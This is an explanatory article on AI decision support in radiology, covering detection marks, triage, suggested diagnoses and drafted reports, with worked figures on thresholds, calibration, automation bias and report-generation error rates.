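# Decision support and decision making in radiology AI, and whether the pattern transfers to health records and other clinical fields

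## Support and decision in image reading: the basic terms

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient before the clinician decides what to do. Much of it is now used in radiology, the specialty that diagnoses disease from X-ray, CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Developers train the software on large collections of images with known findings. It then marks suspicious areas on new images, or names what they show or gives a probability for it. A radiologist looks at the image and the output together and writes the report. This arrangement is older than the current wave of AI. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) dates the first radiology product on the official US list, a detection program for mammograms (breast X-rays), to 1998.

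Other fields now use this arrangement. Software marks polyps during colonoscopy, the camera examination of the bowel, and analyses the electrical tracings of the heart. Electronic health records are a harder case. A person can look over all of an X-ray, but a record may hold thousands of notes, test results, prescriptions and old reports, and software has to find the few that matter before it can support anyone. What carries over from radiology depends on the part of the arrangement in question and on who actually decides at that point.

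In radiology, a reader is the clinician who interprets an image. A reader is aided if there is software output to consult, and unaided otherwise.

### One chest radiograph, from exposure to signature

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman has had a cough for six weeks. Her family doctor sends her for a chest radiograph, which shows a nodule (a small round spot) about 12 mm across and partly behind a rib. It could be an early lung cancer.

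A radiographer positions the patient and makes the exposure. Software inside the X-ray machine can help with the positioning and remove noise from the image. The software changes the image everyone later works from, but it produces no finding at this stage.

The image goes to the hospital's archive and joins the worklist, the queue of unread examinations. Software can analyse the image before anyone reads it and move it towards the front of the queue. Some products also send a message. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the sale of one that alerts the stroke team when a CT scan of the blood vessels suggests a blocked artery in the brain.

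Once the radiologist opens the image, software can draw a box around the nodule, and may also give a probability that it is malignant. It can also take measurements, fetch last year's film and point out what has changed. The radiologist then dictates a report or corrects a software-written draft. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of these arrangements, describes another possible check, in which software compares the radiologist's text with its own findings on the image and raises an alert only where the two disagree. This would give a radiologist who had overlooked the nodule a second chance to find it. After the radiologist signs the report, it goes back to the family doctor, who orders a CT scan.

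Software can also issue the result itself, with no clinician reading the image. This is called autonomous reporting, and certified products for it exist.

### Four kinds of output and their official names

A region mark is a box, outline or heat map that shows the reader where to look. Regulators use the term CADe (computer-assisted detection) for software that detects and marks such regions. In guidance reissued in 2022, the FDA defines these systems as those intended to "identify, mark, highlight, or in any other manner direct attention to" parts of an image that may be abnormal. The category includes programs that find lung nodules, but not programs that measure a tumour somebody has already found or trace the outline of the liver.

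Computer-assisted diagnosis (CADx) software suggests a diagnosis, which may be a named finding, a category or a probability. The FDA's definition covers the likelihood of disease, its type, severity and stage, and a recommended intervention. One of the agency's examples is a program that marks nodules on a chest CT and gives each a score for the probability of cancer. A separate regulation covers products that combine detection and diagnosis, which are labeled CADe/x.

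Worklist order is also an output, even if nothing appears on the image. Software that reorders the queue or sends an alert is called CADt, for triage and notification. The name is easily confused with "computer-triage" devices, the FDA's term in the same guidance for software that reduces or removes care that a clinician now provides, for instance by picking out normal MRI scans that nobody then reads. CADt changes a scan's place in the queue, but a radiologist still reads it.

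A finished report is complete text about the examination. Usually it is a draft, and the radiologist can change any word before signing. In autonomous reporting, it is issued unchanged. None of the three CAD names was coined to describe report text, but whether the report is a draft or is issued directly matters far more to the patient than which name is used.

### Telling support from decision

A workable test for telling decision support from decision making is to ask what happens to the patient if no clinician acts on the output, and what happens if no clinician looks at anything beyond it.

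| Output | If no clinician acts on it | If no clinician looks past it |
|---|---|---|
| Region mark | The reader interprets the image as if unaided | A finding outside the marks goes unseen |
| Suggested diagnosis | The reader's own diagnosis stands | The software's diagnosis enters the report |
| Worklist order | The scan has already moved in the queue | An urgent scan without a flag waits its turn |
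| Draft report | The reader writes one from scratch | The draft becomes the report, errors included |
| Report issued without a reader | The result goes out all the same | The result stands |

Marks, suggestions and drafts count as support in the middle column because a clinician can ignore them and the patient still gets an ordinary reading. The right-hand column depends on how people behave. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of the company Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is right 95 times in 100 and a radiologist who accepts its result 99 times in 100. At least four of the results this radiologist accepts must be wrong. Kottler's remedy is to track agreement over time and talk to the radiologist. If the radiologist accepted all 100 results, patients would get the same results without the radiologist, who would still sign the readings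 but decide in name only.

Software that reorders a worklist can delay a patient's scan without any clinician choosing the delay. Suppose ten head CT scans are waiting and each takes ten minutes to read. The third in line shows a bleed that the software misses. The software flags five scans from further back and moves them to the front, so the patient with the bleed waits 70 minutes for a reader instead of 20. Reading the scan correctly does not undo the 50-minute delay. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* cites a simulation with this pattern for chest radiographs, in which reordering cut the average time to a report on a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes, but the longest waits could grow unless the hospital added safeguards.

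So support and decision are the ends of a scale, and the place of a product on it depends partly on the department that uses it. Regulation works differently. The FDA sorts software by what the maker intends it to do, and a CADx product remains CADx both where readers check each suggestion and where they wave them all through. (The law has further criteria of its own for what counts as support.)

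### Sensitivity, specificity and the operating point

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader or a program correctly flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly left unflagged. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest radiograph and 50 of them have a nodule. If software flags 45 of the 50, its sensitivity is 90%. If it leaves 855 of the other 950 unflagged, its specificity is also 90%. It has then flagged 95 people without a nodule, who make up about two thirds of the 140 people flagged. Any test produces many false alarms when the condition is uncommon, as most diseases are.

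The software raises a flag when a score exceeds a threshold, called the operating point, which somebody has to choose. With a lower threshold, the same program might catch 48 of the 50 nodules but raise 190 false flags (sensitivity 96%, specificity 80%). With a higher one, it might catch 40 and raise only 38 false flags (sensitivity 80%, specificity 96%). Because the program is equally good at both settings, a buyer learns very little from a sensitivity figure quoted without its specificity.

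Accuracy improves when sensitivity or specificity rises and the other does not fall. In a 2025 study of prostate MRI summarised in the same review, 61 readers from 17 countries assessed 360 examinations. With software, their sensitivity for clinically significant cancer rose from 94.3% to 96.8%, and their specificity rose from 46.7% to 50.1%. Among the patients, this meant three more cancers found and ten fewer false alarms. The improvement was modest, but a change of threshold alone would not have raised both figures.

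### Double reading and automation bias

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each examination independently, which is called double reading. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer. Each reader identifies 48 of them, but only 42 are on both lists, so together the readers find 54. Where they disagree, a third reader or a discussion decides, and the programme keeps the six extra cancers only if that decision is correct. The gain comes entirely from the readers missing different cancers, so two readers who missed the same 12 women would do no better than one.

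The same arithmetic is the main argument for pairing a reader with software. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford University, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a theoretical tool that detects 95% of the nodules on a chest CT, while radiologists detect 90%. He argued that replacing the radiologists would be a mistake because they would catch some of the 5% that the tool missed. They can do this only if they keep looking for nodules that the tool hasn't flagged.

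Automation bias is over-reliance on software, or more narrowly the failure to keep looking. A reader may follow wrong advice, or may miss a finding because the software did not flag it. Knowable Magazine calls the second error automation complacency, while *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* treats both as automation bias. The review cites a controlled mammography experiment in which trainees were right in about 80% of cases when the software was right, and in about 20% when it was wrong.

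Neither percentage measures unaided reading, so the 60-point gap combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. In a randomised study from the same review that compared clinicians with their own baseline, systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by roughly 9 to 11 percentage points. The software's explanations of its output did not reduce this loss.

### How common the software is in 2026

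The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. After the update of 4 September 2026, the list had 1,614 entries, of which 1,230 (76.2%) were radiology devices. Cardiovascular devices were second, with 154. By Alshahrani's count, the agency authorised 18 AI-enabled devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Radiology's share was higher in 2020–2022, at 85.7%. It has fallen because other specialties grew faster, though the number of radiology devices is still rising.

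These totals count authorisations, so a new version of an old product can add another entry. When Alshahrani grouped the entries by maker and product name, 1,195 distinct devices remained, 73.5% of them in radiology. Aidoc, which makes triage software, had 35 entries but only six product names. About a quarter of the list (399 entries) consists of imaging systems such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners. The AI in these systems typically cleans up the image or helps with the set-up and offers no separate diagnosis. The main code for triage and notification software has 86 entries. The list also has omissions, because the agency finds devices mainly by searching public documents for AI-related terms. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the list as not comprehensive.

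A place on the list also doesn't show that a device helps patients. All but 18 of the radiology entries came through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and publications for every device cleared by early December 2025 and could link 34 to a registered prospective trial. Researchers had measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions for three of the cleared devices.

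Lee and Youn (2026) write in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that "authorization is not adoption", and figures on use are scarcer than figures on authorization. The best come from the United Kingdom, where the heads of all radiology departments answered the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*. Three-quarters of departments use AI, up from 69% in 2024, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, and 58% use it to help identify features of interest on scans. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*, a practising radiologist's guide from 2026, however, reports that widespread clinical adoption remains limited. Both accounts may well be right, since a department that runs one tool on one kind of scan presumably counts as a user.

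Report drafting is the least settled of the four outputs. Only 11% of UK departments use AI for it. In the United States, Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, found no authorised device of any kind that used generative AI, the technology that composes new text, as of September. However, the FDA has given its breakthrough designation, which speeds up development and review but does not permit sale, to Aidoc's software for drafting chest radiograph reports (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same status for its own drafting software (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

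## How software marks a region of an image

The software draws the box around the nodule on the 62-year-old woman's radiograph in several steps. It first converts the image to a standard size and brightness. It then proposes candidate regions where something might be wrong, far more than the reader will see. A rib crossing a blood vessel or the shadow of a nipple can become a candidate. The software scores each candidate, merges those that overlap, and drops those that score below the operating point. It then draws a box, circle or outline around each remaining candidate.

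Transpara, a commercial program for mammograms, gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100, as Gommers (2026) explains in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, a doctoral thesis from Nijmegen. One recent version marks only regions that score 43 or higher. The program marks calcifications (tiny deposits of calcium) with a diamond and soft tissue lesions with a circle, and shows the score beside each mark. The highest score on any region also determines the risk category for the whole examination.

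A detector learns where to put its marks from images on which radiologists have outlined each lesion. During training, the program adjusts its weights so that candidate regions overlapping an outline score higher and those on healthy tissue score lower. Outlining each lesion takes radiologists' time, and hospital archives hold many more images with a report that names the finding but no outline showing where it is.

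### Heat maps

A classifier can learn from those images. It analyses the whole image and returns one probability, such as the probability of a nodule somewhere in the chest. It gives no location, so developers often add a heat map, a coloured overlay that a separate calculation produces after the classifier has run.

Grad-CAM is a widely used method for marking a region of an image. A typical classifier passes the image through layers of filters, and the later layers use a coarser grid than the early ones. For each filter in the last of these layers, Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the final score would rise if the filter responded more. It weights each filter's response map by that number, adds the maps together and stretches the total over the image. In one common design, the last layer is a grid of 7 by 7 cells. On a radiograph 35 cm wide, each cell is about 5 cm across, much larger than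 the 12 mm nodule in our example.

Software can turn a heat map into a box without anyone having to outline a lesion. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality Detection*, from October 2026, describes a procedure for images of bones and joints in which the software keeps the areas with an activation above 0.6, finds the largest connected patch and draws a rectangle around it. A reader who sees the rectangle can't tell whether it came from a detector or from a classifier that was given no information about position.

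Tests of heat maps usually compare them with an expert's outline. The standard measure is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. In *SHAMSUL* (2023), a test of Grad-CAM on chest radiographs, an example with a lung opacity scored 0.35, and the best example with a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, scored 0.32. The heat map for the lung opacity covered the whole area the expert had outlined, so it must have been almost three times as large as the outlined area. *AutoSIGHT* (2025) cites a benchmark of seven heat-map methods on chest radiographs, in which Grad-CAM came first but all seven did poorly against human experts.

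*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, from February 2026, gives a better result, a mean overlap of 0.72 on 912 CT images, with failures mainly on faint nodules and those under 3 mm. A CT slice shows the lung without the ribs and heart overlapping it, which may explain some of the difference. Looser criteria also give better results. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest radiograph classifier from May 2026, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps and found that 95 matched the expected region completely or partly. All 100 came from images that the program had classified correctly, and nine still showed visible attention to artefacts.

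The choice of method also affects the heat map. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a 2024 paper on tuberculosis screening, applied two heat-map methods to the same classifier and radiographs. The results mostly agreed, but sometimes differed in how large an area they highlighted and how strongly. The paper also shows heat maps for radiographs that the classifier wrongly called abnormal. A heat map's colours normally run from its own lowest value to its highest, so a red patch appears somewhere even when the classifier is wrong.

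### Counting true and false marks

Sensitivity and specificity, as defined for whole examinations, ignore location, so a program that marks the left lung when the nodule is in the right would get credit for a correct flag. Free-response evaluation checks each mark separately. The program may place any number of marks on an image. A mark counts as a hit if it overlaps a lesion or falls within an agreed distance of one, and as a false mark otherwise. Testers calculate the share of lesions marked and the average number of false marks per image at different thresholds, then plot one against the other. The false-mark axis has no upper limit because an image can have any number of false marks.

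Measured sensitivity also depends on whether a study counts women or abnormalities on individual films. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a 2003 study, ran early software on 120 mammograms that readers had passed as negative. Of these, 31 belonged to women who later had an interval cancer. The software marked the cancer in at least one view for 16 of the 31, a sensitivity of 51.6%. But reviewers could see 43 abnormalities on the individual films, and the software marked 18 of them, or 42%. It placed 340 marks, slightly more than one per film, and marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 women without cancer.

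The same imaginary program runs at two thresholds on images from 10,000 screened women, 60 of whom have cancer. We assume it makes one true mark for each cancer it finds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| False marks per examination | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Cancers marked | 54 | 48 |
| False marks | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share of marks that are true | about 1% | about 9% |

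At the lower threshold, the software finds six more cancers and makes 4,500 more false marks, or 750 for each additional cancer. Ten thousand examinations is roughly a year's work for a screening radiologist in the Netherlands, where the 12 radiologists in one experiment that Gommers describes read a median of 11,000 a year. Each week, a radiologist reading 10,000 a year would see about one true mark and 96 false ones at the lower threshold, compared with almost one true mark and about ten false ones at the higher threshold.

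### Why early mammography software disappointed

In 2001, three years after mammography detection software was first approved, US radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) puts the cost at over $400 million a year.

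Early evidence from practice was discouraging. Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in three US states adopted the software. Researchers linked 429,345 mammograms from all 43 to cancer registries, and compared the seven with the others and with their own earlier results. After adoption, the seven recalled 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and the biopsy rate rose by almost a fifth. The cancer detection rate went from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. For every 10,000 mammograms, there were about 310 more recalls and 0.5 more cancers detected. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but there were only 156 cancers after adoption, and the increase could have been due to chance.

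These mammograms were on film, and the people reading them were new to the software, which may have affected the results. Lehman and colleagues examined digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. In their study, 271 radiologists read 495,818 mammograms with the software and 129,807 without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women both with and without the software. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, sensitivity was 83.3% with the software and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this last result, which comes from a subgroup in an observational study.

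Their main explanation is the number of false marks. On the most optimistic view, the software would raise sensitivity by 20%, or about one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women screened. To find it, a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks and act on the correct one.

Laboratory studies had made this look easier, because they used selected mammograms and measured only whether the software marked the cancers. Studies that involved readers could also mislead. In the 2003 study, 19 radiologists read the 120 mammograms with and without marks. With marks, the share of cancers they identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, and the share of women without cancer they recalled rose from 16.9% to 23.9%. If the same percentages held for our 10,000 women, radiologists using the marks would find six more cancers and recall about 700 more women unnecessarily. The exchange looks more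 reasonable in the study because a quarter of its women had cancer.

How readers responded to the false marks is less clear. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* (2008) found that readers were more likely to recall women whose mammograms the software had marked, including women without cancer, and that recalls were more common when the marks were larger. The marks may have influenced the readers, or the readers and the software may have picked out the same odd-looking tissue. A large reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite found that the marks had no effect in either direction. Another found that readers were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked, which would explain how sensitivity could fall.

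### What has changed since

Much of the early software used rules that engineers wrote by hand to detect features such as bright specks or lines that radiate from a dense centre. Current programs learn their features from large sets of mammograms and separate cancers from healthy tissue much better. Gommers reports Transpara's results for 150 Dutch mammograms, half of them with cancer. Of the 75 women without cancer, 47 had no region that scored 40 or more, whereas the 2003 program left only 16 of 89 such women unmarked. At the top of the scale, 59 of the 75 cancers scored at least 80, and none of the healthy examinations did.

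The two sets of mammograms are different, so the comparison is rough. Because cancer is rare, healthy women with a region that scores 40 or more would still far outnumber women with cancer. If 28 in 75 healthy women have such a region, that is about 3,700 of our 10,000, compared with 60 with cancer. High scores are far more informative. None of the 75 healthy women had one, but the true rate could still be as high as 4%, or up to 400 healthy women in 10,000. Only screening itself can establish the rate, and AI has done better in screening than the old software did. In a Swedish study, replacing one of two readers with AI raised cancer detection by 4%.

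### How marks shift a reader's gaze

Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used early eye trackers, which record where a reader's gaze comes to rest, to classify the nodules that radiologists missed on chest films. According to *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation*, about 30% were search errors, in which the reader never looked at the nodule. About 25% were recognition errors, in which the reader's gaze rested on the nodule for less than 600 milliseconds. The other 45% were decision errors, in which the reader looked for longer but still did not report the nodule. A mark shows the reader where to look, so it would presumably help most with search errors.

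*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, July 2025) reports an experiment in which 12 Dutch screening radiologists read the 150 mammograms described above, first unaided and then, at least 52 days later, with Transpara. The software displayed its risk category immediately and its marks after a click. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader rates a random cancer as more suspicious than a random healthy examination, rose from 0.93 unaided to 0.97 with Transpara, and was 0.99 for the software alone. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2% and their specificity from 89.0% to 91.1%, but neither change was statistically significant.

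Aided readers looked at the lesions for longer (5.4 seconds, against 4.4 unaided), and their fixations covered less of the breast (9.5%, against 11.1%). They did not reach the lesion any sooner. Their average reading time hardly changed (30.8 seconds, against 29.4), but they spent five seconds less on examinations in the low-risk category and over ten seconds more on those at medium-high risk.

Readers missed cancers in 165 readings when unaided and in 115 with the software. Based on the percentages Gommers gives for each type of error, search errors fell from roughly 21 to 10, recognition errors from 50 to 24, and decision errors from 94 to 81. The change in the proportions of the three types was not statistically significant, but most of the reduction seems to have come from cancers that the readers had already looked at when unaided. The software therefore probably gave them a reason to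 take a faint finding seriously, as well as showing them where to look.

The pattern was different on chest radiographs. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 radiographs with boxes visible from the start. The boxes were simulated, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. The radiologists knew these figures but believed the boxes came from AI. When a box correctly marked a lesion, the radiologists' eyes reached it 1.3 seconds sooner. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. All three found more of the marked lesions, but specificity fell for two of them, from 95.0% to 76.7% and from 96.7% to 86.7%.

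The display may explain part of the difference from mammography, since the Dutch readers could search first and ask for marks later. The order of the sessions may also contribute. Matsumoto's readers saw the boxes in their first session and may have been quicker the second time, whereas the Dutch readers began unaided. The chest study had three readers, too few to separate these effects.

### What an unmarked area tells the reader

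An unmarked area has usually scored below the threshold, but the reader can't see by how much. In the Transpara version that marks from 43 upwards, a region scoring 42 looks the same as one scoring 1. A missing mark also doesn't rule out problems the program wasn't built to detect. A nodule detector, for example, leaves a broken rib unmarked. Occasionally marks are missing because of a fault, as in the Dutch experiment, where a technical error kept the marks for two examinations off the screen.

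When the software marks nothing on a whole examination, the woman is much less likely to have cancer. If each false mark among the 10,000 women falls on a different healthy woman, the higher threshold leaves 9,452 examinations unmarked, 12 of which contain a cancer. The lower threshold leaves 4,946 unmarked, six of which contain a cancer. At either threshold, a woman without a mark has a risk of about 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 167 before the software ran. A reader has good reason to feel reassured by an unmarked examination, although some of these examinations still contain cancers to find.

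Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, measured how often readers find cancers that the software misses. Ten readers from the English breast screening programme read 60 mammograms unaided, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which drew a mark at any score of 10 or more out of 100. The set included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software, or from about ten of the 14 to between five and six.

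At these percentages, a reader would find between eight and nine of the 12 cancers left unmarked at the higher threshold when working unaided, but fewer than five with the software. To make up that loss, the marks would have to help the reader find about four more of the other 48 cancers. This is possible, since unaided readers miss some of those too, but the net benefit is smaller than one would expect from the software's sensitivity alone.

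The readers' eye movements changed only slightly. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. The average fixation was also 0.02 seconds shorter on one group of cases, but the sources disagree about which group. The conference abstract reports this for healthy women with false marks, while AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the journal article, reports it for the missed cancers. Changes this small are unlikely to explain why sensitivity fell by nearly half. More probably, readers looked at many of these cancers and dismissed them.

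Marks with low scores may reassure readers in the same way. For healthy women whose mammograms had false marks from the software, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One of these women had three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a false finding on her mammogram without the software, and two did so with it. The readers may have taken a low score to mean that the area was probably harmless, but they were also seeing the mammogram for the second time.

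The researchers recommend choosing thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers can dismiss false marks. They also advise against adding marks, because median reading time was 25 seconds for examinations with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The two recommendations conflict for any one program, since a lower threshold catches more cancers by drawing more marks.

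## How software suggests a diagnosis or drafts a report

The nodule inside the box on the 62-year-old woman's radiograph could be a cancer, a scar from an old infection or a benign growth. Software that suggests a diagnosis goes beyond marking the nodule and names what it might be.

### From image to probability

An image classifier calculates a raw score for each finding it has learned. The score can be any number, and the formula 1/(1 + e^−z) converts a score z into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 2 becomes 88%, and a score of −2 becomes 12%. If the software applies the formula to each finding separately, it can give a high probability to both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung, since a patient may have both.

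When diagnoses exclude each other, developers usually raise e to the power of each score and divide each result by the total of the results. Suppose the nodule scores 2 for cancer, 1 for a scar and 0 for a benign growth. The probabilities are then 67%, 24% and 9%, and sorting them gives a ranked list. They add up to 100% even if the woman has something that isn't on the list.

Software that sorts images into categories also needs a rule for which findings belong in each category. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) studied a system in Singapore that shows a probability for each finding and sorts chest radiographs into four levels. The system rates an image as critical if it finds a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung), urgent if it finds a nodule, and non-urgent if it finds a calcification.

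### Calibration

A program is calibrated if about 70% of the cases it scores at 70% have the disease, and likewise for other scores. Testers check this by grouping cases with similar scores and counting how many in each group have the disease. If only 50 of 100 nodules scored at 70% turn out to be cancer, the program overestimates the risk in that range.

A program can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 60 in 10,000 screened women had breast cancer, a program that gave every woman a 0.6% chance of having it would be calibrated, but it couldn't distinguish the women with cancer from those without. Another program might rank women very well by risk but give percentages twice as high as they should be. Developers can correct those percentages without retraining the program by fitting a curve that converts its scores into observed frequencies.

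A score out of 100 may not be a probability. If the rate in the Dutch mammography experiment held in screening, healthy women with a Transpara score of 40 or more would outnumber those with cancer by at least 60 to 1, so a score of 43 can't mean a 43% chance of cancer.

### Combining a suggestion with the reader's own view

A radiologist looks at a nodule and estimates a 20% chance that it is cancer. The software then flags it as malignant. How much the radiologist should raise the estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of cancers the software flags divided by the share of harmless nodules it flags. If the software's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the ratio is 90/10, or 9.

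The calculation uses odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A 20% chance is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 9 gives 2.25, and converting back to a probability (2.25/3.25) gives about 69%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients to whom the radiologist gives a 20% chance of cancer, 20 have cancer, and the software flags 18 of them. It also flags eight of the other 80, so 18 of the 26 flagged patients have cancer.

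This works only if the flag adds evidence that the radiologist hasn't already counted. Suppose the radiologist said 20% because the nodule has a ragged edge, and the software also responds mainly to ragged edges. Among patients like this one, it might flag 30% of the harmless nodules instead of 10%. The ratio is then 90/30, or 3, and the updated probability is about 43%. If the flag added no new evidence, the ratio would be 1 and the radiologist should stay at 20%.

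| Reader's estimate beforehand | After a flag, ratio 9 | After a flag, ratio 3 | After no flag, ratio 1/9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 69% | 43% | 3% |
| 50% | 90% | 75% | 10% |

A reader can't determine which ratio applies from published sensitivity and specificity. To find out, researchers would have to record readers' opinions before showing them the output, then count the flags among patients about whom the readers had held the same opinion. In practice, readers may also give the output more or less weight than the calculation assumes.

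Likelihood ratios vary widely in practice. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked reports against same-day CT scans in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*. AIRead, a commercial drafting model, reported a lung opacity in 77.8% of the patients who had one and in 29.4% of those who didn't, a ratio of 2.6. A reader who had put the chance of an opacity at 20% would raise it to about 40% after AIRead reported one.

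At the other extreme, *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for flagging unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention. Its positive likelihood ratio works out at about 1,300. But only 33 of 97,651 radiographs met the study's criteria for such a case, so even among flagged radiographs, only 31% (24 of 78) met them.

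A reader has to convert a program's probability before using it in this way, because it already includes an assumption about how common the disease is. Suppose developers calibrated a program on nodules of which half were cancer, and it gives a new nodule a 70% chance of cancer. The image evidence has moved the odds from 1:1 to 7:3, multiplying them by about 2.3. In a clinic where 5% of nodules are cancer, the same evidence raises the chance to only 11%. The program's probabilities would be much too high there, even if it analysed the images just as well.

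### Why a suggestion is harder to check than a mark

A suggested diagnosis is harder for a radiologist to check than a mark showing where to look. If the software draws a box on the scan, the radiologist can look inside it and will often see at once that it surrounds a rib crossing a blood vessel. If the software reports "Cancer, 70%", the radiologist has nothing to look at beyond the nodule itself. A harmless nodule wouldn't prove the percentage wrong, because 30% of nodules with that score should be harmless. To judge the percentage, the radiologist would need the outcomes of dozens of patients, which arrive months later from biopsies and follow-up scans.

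The Singapore system shows a heat map beside each probability, so the radiologist at least knows which part of the image to examine. Astra, a model that drafts CT reports, gives locations only in words, so a radiologist who reads that there is a small cyst in the kidney has to find it among hundreds of slices.

### What goes into a draft report and what comes out

Huang and colleagues describe a drafting model that Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in the Chicago area, built for its own use. The model receives the new radiograph and one earlier examination side by side in a single square image. It also receives a line of text giving the type of examination, the reason for it, the time since the earlier one and the radiologist's name. One part of the model cuts the image into small patches and converts them into numbers. Another part writes the report one word or word fragment at a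 time, choosing each based on the image, the line of text and the words already written.

The draft takes a median of three seconds and appears as a template in the radiologist's usual reporting software. The radiologist then edits it, much as a senior doctor corrects a trainee's report. The editing can be heavy, with radiologists making about three changes for every ten words of the draft for a typical chest radiograph, and about six for other body parts.

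Other tools assemble a draft from separate findings. In Singapore, the radiologist accepts or rejects each finding, and the software puts the accepted ones into a structured report. HOPPR's Presto, which went on sale in June 2026, takes findings from the AI models a practice has chosen and places them in the radiologist's own templates, according to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026). This method limits what can appear in the text, but a false finding from a model still ends up in the draft.

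### Typical errors

Drafts can include findings that aren't there, leave out findings that are, or put a finding on the wrong side. They can also compare the image with an earlier one that the model never received, probably because radiologists' reports often say that something is unchanged since a previous examination. A model trained to imitate those reports will produce the phrase whether or not it has a previous image. In *Astra*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) rewrote such comparisons before training their CT model.

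Models vary widely in how often they invent content. Lim and colleagues had three chest radiologists rate reports on 478 emergency patients, without knowing which were written by the hospital's radiologists and which by each of five models. The raters looked for content that could not be derived from a single frontal radiograph, such as a measurement or the patient's history. They found it in 0.3% of ratings for AIRead and in 5.4% to 17.4% for the other four models.

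The same raters judged that 13.9% of the radiologists' reports had an unacceptable and clinically significant miss, compared with 5.3% of AIRead's and 43.0% of those from Lingshu, an open-source model. Yet they rated Lingshu's language clear in 88.0% of cases, compared with 78.1% for the radiologists, so clear writing is a poor guide to accuracy. AIRead's advantage over the radiologists calls for some caution because residents wrote many of the original reports, a doctors' strike had increased the workload for part of the period, and two of the study's authors are affiliated with AIRead's maker.

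The comparison came out differently for MAIRA-X, a chest radiograph model from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed its drafts and the original reports for 561 examinations, with three reviewers for each. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the drafts and 3.0% of the originals. When the three most senior reviewers re-examined these errors and decided by majority, the figures fell to 3.1% and 1.2%.

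Omissions accounted for most of the difference in overall errors. At least one finding or device was missing from 12.7% of the drafts and 8.0% of the originals, while errors within sentences were almost equally common in both (12.3% and 11.0%). Editing is probably least effective against omissions, because there is no wrong sentence for the radiologist to notice. Even wrong sentences are easy to disagree about, as only one of the three reviewers flagged more than 80% of the errors.

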